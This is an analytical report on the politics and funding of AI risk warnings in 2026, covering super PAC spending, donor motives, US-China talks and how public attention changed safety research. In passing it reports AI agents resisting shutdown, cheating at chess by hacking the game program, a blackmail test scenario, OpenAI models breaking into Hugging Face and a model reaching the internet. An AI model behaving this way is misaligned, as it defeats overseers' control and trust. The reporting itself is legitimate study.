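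Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement. The paper assumes that a pause removes all risk, which favours their conclusion, but they concede that the conditions for a stable moratorium currently look limited.

There is less evidence from real politics. Ted Cruz, J. D. Vance and President Trump all answered calls for regulation by talking about competition, but they would probably have done so whatever safety advocates said. Advocates who want a slowdown have reason to be wary of the China argument, but no one has shown that a speech such as Clark's made a lawmaker vote for faster development. Researchers could test the claim by giving legislative staff the same warning with and without a passage about China, then asking them to choose between a pause, export controls and more funding for AI.

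### Talks with China and a call from the United Nations

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI with each other. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. In early October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would propose an incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The administration was therefore preparing for AI accidents, although its president had called an AI takeover a hoax. It could do so without accepting that AI might cause extinction.

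Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the Chinese account was that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released afterwards (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

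Bessent's version covers much less than China's. A rule that an officer must approve each strike would not stop a company from training a system that escapes its control. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi made a similar promise, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. Judging by the public record, the 2026 agreement covers more weapons but has less in writing to hold either side to it.

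On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, technology executives urged the United Nations to act, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Unlike the Paris Call, his proposal set a deadline, but he can't bind any country. The governments that would have to agree include the two that did not join the Paris Call and gave differing accounts of their own talks.

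## Who pays for the message, and the dispute over motives

Each side in the fight over these bills accuses the other of speaking for its donors. Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that political committees funded with AI money spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the November 2026 US elections. Some of the money came from people who want stronger safeguards on AI, and some from people who want as few rules as possible.

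### What the records cover and what they miss

Election filings are the most detailed source on who pays for the message. In the United States, a super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it works independently of the candidates. It must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission. A "social welfare" nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and it can pass their money to a super PAC, which then reports only the nonprofit's name. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is one such nonprofit. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found filings showing it gave $24.3 million to three super PACs, but they don't show who gave the money to Public First Action.

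Leading the Future, the largest network on the other side, is a super PAC, so its donors are public, but its payments are harder to trace. The Intercept found that it had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. In May, Bloomberg (2026) had reported on a complaint about the transparency of AI-related political spending. The committees denied wrongdoing.

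Even fully disclosed spending may not have paid for a message about AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's money paid for one advert praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior", and neither mentioned AI. Committees funded by Public First Action also supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas without mentioning AI. Election spending is therefore a poor measure of spending on communicating AI risk or playing it down.

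Grant databases also make it hard to tell how much money goes to communicating AI risk. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, and Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, estimates that it has given about $336 million to AI safety research and governance since 2014. That figure doesn't separate communication from research. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* page lists $7.3 million in grants to the science video maker Kurzgesagt between December 2021 and May 2023. The entries mention video production and translation but no subject, so they don't show whether any of the money paid for videos about AI.

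Nonprofits' tax returns often appear a year or more after the spending. Lobbying registers appear sooner but are vague. For example, Green-Lowe cites the $24 million Meta spent on lobbying in 2024, but that total covers every subject the company lobbied on.

### The sums

The figures below come from several sources besides Koltai and Longterm Wiki. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks nonprofits, reports the gift to the Future of Life Institute, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports the institute's fund for video makers. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) gives the election total for safety groups. Some rows overlap, so adding them up would count some dollars twice.

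| Who paid | For what | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | Gift to the Future of Life Institute | $665.8 million in cryptocurrency | 2021 |
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety research and governance | about $336 million | since 2014 |
| Future of Life Institute | Work by content creators | $100,000 a month (planned) | from 2025 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action's education and policy work | $40 million | February and July 2026 |
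| AI safety groups and individual donors | American election races | $48 million | 2026 elections, to mid-October |
| Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Leading the Future | $125 million (reported) | from August 2025 |
| Meta | Lobbying on all subjects | $24 million | 2024 |

Buterin's gift is far larger than any other funding to a single group. The institute's creator fund would cost $1.2 million a year, or less than 0.2% of the gift. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, helped found the institute in 2014 and is one of the field's most influential donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, had given the institute $500,000 by the end of 2022.

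Some of Leading the Future's $125 million may have been promised but not received. Koltai found that it had paid out about $52 million, and Bot Mutiny reports that its whole network held $34 million in October. Together these account for at most $86 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a second donation of $25 million after a revolt by the company's staff.

By mid-October the safety side had apparently spent more on the elections. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) puts Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million, compared with Curi's figure of $48 million for safety groups and donors, although the two counts don't cover the same kinds of payment. The most money went to a Democratic primary in New York in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting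 or opposing Alex Bores, who had written a state law on AI safety. Most of the money supported him, but he lost. Leading the Future gained little from his defeat, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation".

Donors also pay for messages about AI that have little to do with extinction. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a $500 million pledge by a group of foundations as an effort to keep people at the centre of AI's development. That is more than Longterm Wiki's total for Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety, but most of the money is still only pledged. In May 2026 the foundations awarded their first $8 million in joint grants and set aside another $10 million for a later open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18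 Million in New Grants* (2026).

### Anthropic's gift and its missing condition

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, which it said would "support public education about AI". Reuters reported that the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates", and many other outlets assumed the same. Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Neither the company nor the group had corrected the earlier reports. Anthropic mentioned the condition only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law on political contributions by government contractors.

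The mistake probably helped Public First Action. Transformer points out that politicians who thought Anthropic's money would protect them had less reason to fear Leading the Future. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it said openly that the group could not use either gift to influence an election. It described the donation as a way of "trying to raise the salience" of the debate (Anthropic, 2026).

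The condition restricts less than it seems to. A social welfare nonprofit can't make elections its main activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Each dollar Anthropic gives for education can therefore let the group spend almost a dollar of someone else's money on elections. Education can also look much like campaigning. One of the group's adverts told viewers that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. It didn't tell them how to vote, so it may not count as political activity.

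People at Anthropic can give their own money without such a condition. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). News outlets reported different totals for his employees' donations. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the coverage, found totals of $1.26 million and $2.2 million.

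Public First Action campaigns mostly on subjects other than extinction. Its co-founder Chris Stewart said it is concerned with children, American workers and keeping advanced technology from China. Donors who fear a catastrophe may therefore be paying for messages that don't mention it.

### Who started Humans First?

In March 2026, a few dozen New Yorkers calling themselves Humans First met in a church hall to oppose technology companies imposing AI on the country. Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, represented the Trump-supporting right, and one of the organisers had come from an anti-Trump youth movement. A month later, the group announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021.

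The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, accused its backers of repackaging a plan for regulation to sell it to conservatives. Kremer answered that the group had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who finances Coefficient Giving. She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children.

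Both accounts could be true, since a group can start with one donor's money and later become independent. Records could help settle whether Humans First did. The Center for AI Safety has to list its grants to other organisations in its tax returns, so a payment to Humans First after the split should eventually appear there, though a gift from an individual might not.

The same article reports a claim by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group on the right, that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years. That total includes left-of-centre causes and general grantmaking. Coefficient Giving, widely considered the largest funder of AI safety, spent about 6% of that sum on the subject over a longer period. The $5.9 billion figure is therefore of very little help in working out who pays for warnings about AI.

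### Does attention bring money, or money attention?

Large grants should come before the peaks in public attention to AI risk if donors created the public's interest, and after them if that interest attracted the donors.

| Date | Public attention | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ChatGPT doesn't exist yet | Buterin gives to the Future of Life Institute |
| March–May 2023 | The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement | The Future of Life Institute reports an income of $624,714 for the year |
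| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book in September | The Center for AI Policy runs out of donors; Leading the Future launches in August |
| January 2026 | – | Moskovitz's foundation gives $700,000 for Hinton's safety work |
| June 2026 | The Bores primary | Public First Action raises $20 million in ten days |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay | Brockman withdraws $25 million from Leading the Future |
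| October 2026 | AI risk remains in the news | A nonprofit announces $10 million for journalism about AI |

The Future of Life Institute did the most to create the 2023 peak but gained surprisingly little money from it. InfluenceWatch reports that $600,000 of the institute's income that year came from one person. This doesn't prove that donors were unwilling, because the institute was relying on Buterin's gift and may not have asked for more. Hinton also had to wait for money. The gift described in University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) came more than two and a half years after he left Google, so it can't have paid for his original warning.

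Access to lawmakers doesn't necessarily attract donors. The Center for AI Policy held hundreds of congressional meetings but was running out of money by 2025. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, thought donors who worried about AI gave too much to research and too little to advocacy. He also believed the movement had wasted Congress's alarm in the spring of 2023 because it had neither a concrete policy nor people in Washington to promote one.

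Green-Lowe's diagnosis is plausible, but he had an obvious reason to favour it. Donors may have seen in the same record many meetings but no law. They may also have preferred other groups, or disliked the fact that gifts to this kind of nonprofit aren't tax-deductible. Tax can't be the whole explanation, because Public First Action has the same status and had raised over $80 million by the end of June 2026.

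Unlike the Center for AI Policy in 2025, Public First Action had a rich opponent spending money against its allies. Its organisers credited a backlash against that spending for the $20 million they raised in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Organisers tend to describe their fundraising as a popular uprising, but some donors gave similar reasons. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early campaigning. He worried that politicians would keep quiet about AI for fear of "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity".

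Leading the Future may also have publicised the issue it wanted to keep out of the campaign. Bores said the spending on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He lost, so he has reason to find some good in the result, but spending $21.3 million on a single primary would draw attention to almost any issue.

The September warnings had a clearer effect on the industry's donors than on the safety groups' donors. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future received no new donations from July to September, and that a representative of Ron Conway, one of its early donors, said Conway regretted donating. They attribute Brockman's withdrawal to anger among OpenAI's staff, which Transformer's own reporting had reportedly encouraged. But the quarter started more than two months before Coxon resigned, so some donors may have lost interest before then.

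Money for the safety side was already increasing. In January, Coefficient Giving expected its spending on AI governance to grow during 2026, according to a notice reposted by Granted AI. The $10 million for journalism came from a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement. Tani reported it in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026), four weeks after Coxon's thread. The thread may have prompted the funding, but a programme of that size could easily have been in preparation for months.

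Evidence that money created the September peak is weaker still. Coxon's posts drew far more views than any video that safety groups are known to have sponsored, and nobody has identified a payment behind them. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that before joining either company, Coxon had belonged to a well-organised network of believers that knew how to use the media. Donors spent a decade helping to build that network, and some of the people they supported later worked at AI companies. The donors may therefore have made the reaction possible without paying for the resignation, but comparing dates can't test for such a slow influence.

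The next wave of giving may depend more on the stock market than on the news. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the funding depends on two AI companies listing their shares. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. If much of that goes to AI safety groups, those groups will have a financial interest in the value of a company they are supposed to watch.

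### Do warnings sell the product?

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that talk of extinction works as a pitch to investors because it suggests that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. He jokes, in effect, that a machine that could end civilisation can presumably answer office email. AI companies need enormous sums from investors for a business that has yet to prove itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic both want to sell shares to the public. Serazio, who chairs a university communication department, thinks the pitch works whether or not the speaker intends it, so proof of sincerity doesn't refute his argument.

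Ball adds that the public has learned to treat the people who build AI as the best judges of its dangers. When Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball's point is a fair criticism of that interview, but his claim that the industry imposed the story of extinction is less convincing, because his own article mentions earlier warnings by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

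Alexander gives the fullest reply to such accusations. The 2024 survey found widespread concern among AI researchers, most of whom did not work for a company. Several of the best-known people warning about AI have also left AI companies, some at great expense. By Alexander's account, Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so a financial stake in AI evidently doesn't lead everyone to warn of catastrophe.

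The worry also predates the companies. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei debating strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while Amodei worked outside the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast that he hoped rival organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. Page Hedley, whom he hired as an adviser that year, recalled presenting a plan for such cooperation to OpenAI's executives, and Brockman repeatedly asking how the company would raise more money and win. Nine years later, Brockman and Amodei were donating to opposing political networks.

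This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to sell a product. But commercial interest may still have affected how he describes the danger now, or which remedies he prefers.

Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Recent events give this some support. Curi reports that the warnings have made it harder for politicians to accept the AI industry's money, a result the industry would be unlikely to want from a marketing campaign. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, although many were probably thinking about electricity bills or noise. But a warning that puts off voters can still attract investors, so this evidence doesn't fully answer Serazio.

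The companies' own advertising is more useful than funding records, which can't test the advertising claim. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that companies don't expect fear to win over ordinary customers. Researchers could also check whether companies raise money from investors on better terms after their leaders give a warning, but they would have to separate the warning's effect from that of the new model or scientific result that often prompts it.

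### Rules that would suit the companies

Critics who allege regulatory capture say that large companies ask for rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Tests, audits and security programmes cost about as much for a company with ten customers as for one with ten million. Critics can point more specifically to Anthropic's July statement. Besides testing and independent evaluation, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. Such measures might make the world safer, and they would also protect Anthropic's business.

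On the other side, Anthropic's proposals would let governments fine the company and block its models. The Californian laws discussed earlier applied mainly to the largest developers and left most small ones alone. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Brockman, also spent a great deal to oppose strict rules. If the warnings were the leading companies' plan to protect themselves, Brockman should have sided with Anthropic. However, regulatory capture doesn't require the whole industry to agree, because a rule could help Anthropic against OpenAI as well as against start-ups.

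This claim is easier to test than the one about advertising. A bill's text shows whom it binds and what it requires, and a company's letters to legislators show which clauses it wanted to change. The accusation would be strong if Anthropic regularly supported duties that were easy for it to meet but hard for others, and opposed those that would slow its own releases. The record so far is mixed. The company got California's legislature to weaken SB 1047, as critics would expect, but it now asks for compulsory testing that goes further than the law California eventually passed.

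### Do donors decide what safety groups say?

Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic and major donors to AI safety, so critics have reason to look closely at the groups they fund. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that has a $36 million grant and investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A donor with ties to one company was therefore funding an investigation of that company's main competitor. Redwood may have done the work honestly, but readers of its findings should know about the connection.

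Kokotajlo has a different worry about these ties. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people in AI safety did not raise the alarm to help the companies, but that many risked being "too cozy" with them and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them badly. If he is right, the money makes the message milder, which is almost the opposite of what most critics claim.

The Future of Life Institute is a counterexample to both versions. Tallinn helped found it, yet it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic from building what its investors are funding. The institute also depends on a gift Buterin made years ago, which may give it unusual freedom because a donor can't easily take such money back.

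Grant records can show that a group received money from someone with an interest in its conclusions, but not whether the money changed those conclusions, because donors choose people who already agree with them. A change of position soon after a grant, or a grant that ended soon after an unwelcome report, would be better evidence. The same test applies to critics of the safety groups, including the industry-linked accounts that Johnston identified in September.

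Green-Lowe complained that journalists used to take an "unhealthy interest" in who funded the movement. Their interest seems reasonable given how much money is involved on both sides, but it can draw attention away from AI itself. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money had polarised the field. She said policymakers had come to see AI safety as something to embrace or push back against, when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

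### Distrusting the companies and fearing the technology

Some people share the critics' suspicion of the companies without concluding that AI is harmless. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, took this position in response to the industry's warnings in September. Its director, Evan Greer, said "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but thought people should believe them about the danger. The group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) asks Congress to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid rules that would entrench the largest companies or undermine open-source models.

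Greer's position makes sense because the companies are asking the public to trust them on two separate claims. The first is that the technology is dangerous, which outside researchers can investigate and many also believe. The second is that the companies know which rules would fix the problem. Their financial interests matter much more to the second claim, and they have offered less independent support for it.

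## How public attention changes the research field

If the public is to believe outside researchers about the danger of AI, it matters whether public attention has changed what those researchers study and say. Some have moved from research to persuasion, and others now choose experiments based partly on how well politicians will understand them.

Most of the evidence on how public attention changes the field comes from interviews, fieldwork and organisations' own statements. People usually explain a decision afterwards, when they know how it turned out, and an organisation announcing a new strategy is often trying to attract donors and staff. Outspoken researchers are more likely to agree to an interview than quieter ones.

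### The culture of AI safety

The best-known study of the field began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, was funding AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton wanted to know how so much money would affect a small, close-knit community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

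"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a campus group, join an AI company and spend evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. On episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, co-author Shazeda Ahmed added that forum authors skip peer review and build on one another's posts very quickly because the subject seems so urgent to them. The community had also created its own think tanks and polling organisations, which supplied journalists and policymakers with material.

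The study describes these habits but doesn't compare them with those of other fields, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Economists also have favourite books, career networks and prizes. Ahmed wasn't a neutral observer, and said on the podcast that institutions "so quickly fell for this hype".

The way the paper was published is another weakness. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, collected papers that had struggled to find a publisher and asked the contributors to review one another's work. Metcalf said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that earlier reviewers had found many of the papers too negative or too sweeping about people. He took this as a sign that computing researchers discourage criticism of their own community. He may be right, but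 reviewers who share a contributor's point of view are less likely to notice its flaws.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) objects that the study noted that the community relies on trust and reputation but proposed no minimum standard for its research. This is a little unfair, because the study set out to describe the field. A friendlier source, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, agrees with part of the diagnosis. It argues that safety researchers escaped academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

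### Later interviews and a count of papers

People in the field may agree less than the phrase "epistemic community" suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, reports more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the idea that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. The sample is too small to show how common this disagreement is.

The field has also changed since 2022, partly because of its critics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety researchers responded to complaints that their outlook was narrow by taking up subjects such as technical governance, which includes ways to check that companies follow rules. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Researchers in all disciplines thought studies of human subjects were valuable, but technical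 researchers valued them less and worked less often with people from other disciplines. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees, who had volunteered for a follow-up conversation, were probably already interested in such studies.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025. About 72% were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only about 1% studied people. Catastrophic risks were "almost absent", even though the field bases its public case on them.

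This is a striking difference between what safety researchers publish and what the public hears from them. The difference doesn't show that the researchers disbelieve the warnings, because someone can study a model's internal workings out of fear of losing control of it and never mention that fear in the paper. The count also leaves out forum posts, where, if Ahmed is right, much of the discussion takes place.

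None of these studies followed the same people over time, which would be the best way to see whether attention had changed them. Anthis and colleagues came closest, as their 57 interviews with AI professionals included 13 people interviewed in both 2021 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT. But they found participants through AI events on LinkedIn, and most worked in ordinary technology jobs, so the interviews reveal little about safety researchers.

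### From research to persuasion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the clearest case of an organisation changing its work. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, cited the public's reaction in 2023 as one reason. An article by Yudkowsky had been the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer had opened a Senate forum by asking everyone for their p(doom). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called communication and policy change the institute's "new top priority".

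Public attention probably affected what MIRI chose to do next more than its decision to change direction. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that MIRI's main research effort had "largely failed", and by 2023 its leaders were even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. MIRI was therefore already looking for other work when the public became interested.

Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the longer term, and that regulators and scientific advisers needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. One commenter objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure was poor evidence that the problem was hopeless. Another worried that if alignment research later appeared to succeed, people would stop believing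 MIRI about other risks.

In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy that aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development. MIRI's communications manager had rejected advice to be more diplomatic. The manager wrote that many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a "watered-down version". The manager named none of them, and the claim flatters MIRI, but Jacob Coxon later said something similar about company executives.

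MIRI still does research. Its 2025 fundraising appeal says that donations once produced alignment papers and more recently produced technical governance work and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) listed six new governance papers alongside appearances on Fox News and at a CNBC event. The research now serves MIRI's campaign for a halt, so readers have reason to check whether MIRI would publish a finding that a halt was unworkable.

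### Demonstrations that politicians can follow

MIRI decided against building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities because it thought the abilities it feared most couldn't be shown until it was too late. Palisade Research, Jeffrey Ladish's nonprofit, took the opposite approach. It describes its work as both studying AI systems and informing policymakers and the public. In 2025 it reported that some AI agents resisted being shut down even when told not to, and that some cheated at chess by hacking the program they were playing in. The Wall Street Journal, Fox News and the BBC all covered these results.

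Palisade's staff have also tried out demonstrations in test briefings. In one demonstration, they gave people a minute or two to think about how to solve a simple cipher, then showed them the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model as it tried one idea after another and found the answer. An earlier version with a graduate-level maths problem had made little impression because people couldn't follow the problem or the reasoning. After watching the model solve the cipher, people stopped objecting that AI can't really think, though a Palisade employee suspected that many would still say so if asked.

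This seems a fair way to teach, since the audience sees a real ability on a task it understands. It becomes a problem when researchers choose experiments the same way. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The speaker's colleagues may have had other purposes. Willison (2026) reposted the remark in March, months after the study.

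An experiment that researchers designed to impress legislators can still be sound, but the wish to impress them affects which experiments researchers run. If laboratories favour scenarios that make a good story, blackmail will appear more often in the published results than in a random sample of workplace situations, and less dramatic faults may get too little study.

### New names for the work

A British government body had four names in less than two years. It started as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

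"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies can build. The term is useful for writing rules that spare small firms, but it leaves out much of what worried the ethics camp, such as simple hiring software and facial recognition.

"AI safety" is hard to define. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the most natural definition is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on bias and privacy. They prefer this broad meaning because it lets people judge each project on its merits. Many people in the field, however, use the term mainly for catastrophic risks from future systems. De et al. (2026) describe safety as having become a "strategic discourse" that well-funded organisations shape to influence the public and regulators.

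When the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute, it said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics of the safety groups had pointed out for years that "safety" was ambiguous, and the government resolved the ambiguity against those critics. Three days before the announcement, J. D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

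These changes probably had more to do with new governments than with public opinion, and a new name doesn't necessarily change the research. *Lessons from a Chimp*, the critique of research on scheming, came from the British institute after it became a "security" body, so its staff were evidently still thinking about whether AI might deceive people and escape control.

### Speaking out and holding back

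On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an appeal asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). First-day reports counted either 1,134 signatories or more than 1,200. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all of them, including Dario Amodei, worked at companies building frontier models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) also mentioned senior executives among the signatories.

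The appeal came six weeks before Coxon resigned, so publicity about his resignation can't have prompted it. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face only a week before the appeal. The disclosure may have encouraged people to sign, though the organisers had probably already started work by then.

For most employees, signing took less courage than it appears. Anthropic researchers who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, and the appeal asked the government to develop tools but didn't ask any company to stop anything. Signing a February 2026 letter took more courage, because employees of Google and OpenAI were pressing their own employers to adopt limits on military AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 200 names early on, and some people signed anonymously. The letters had different subjects, but the contrast suggests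 that staff speak more freely when their bosses agree with them.

When a person's name is missing from an open letter, nobody can tell whether they disagreed, were afraid to sign or never saw it. This makes it hard to test Daniel Kokotajlo's worry that safety researchers are too close to the companies. Confidential interviews can help. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 2025 interviews with current and former company scientists, who were anonymous by default and could review their quotes before publication. Anonymity makes it safer to be frank, although some people may soften a remark when they see it in writing. A better test would be to ask a company's staff the same questions twice, once anonymously and once under their own names, and compare the answers.

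### Party lines

The older division in the field is between safety and ethics researchers. Bo and colleagues cite earlier work that found four ways the two camps treat each other, from "radical confrontation" to attempts to build bridges. Party politics played little part in this division. As late as the spring of 2026, Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute boasted to The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

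After Coxon's resignation, many of the critics Johnston studied tried to associate the field with a political party. His evidence covers what the critics said about safety advocates, so it doesn't show that the advocates became more partisan.

A safety group's choice of policy may still associate it with one party. Sanders and Casar's ban comes from the left, while Klobuchar and Cruz's milder bill has sponsors from both parties. A group that campaigns for the ban may find Republican offices less willing to meet it, even if it has never endorsed a candidate. Groups could check this by comparing how many invitations each party's offices accepted before and after September.

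### Did the companies respond to pressure?

AI companies took several safety steps in the autumn of 2026, during the heaviest public criticism they had ever faced.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei promises outside evaluators access much like an employee's |
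| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces such access for six METR staff |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors |

OpenAI's September pause began twelve days after Coxon's thread, but the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since run its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures address the stated problem, and they would do little to impress the public because outsiders can barely see them. OpenAI had also paused some training in August, before Coxon said anything. It would probably have paused in September anyway, but managers may have stopped sooner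 or for longer because they knew another escape would be front-page news.

The new access for evaluators looks more like an answer to critics, because it is meant to let outsiders check what the companies say. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire can publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

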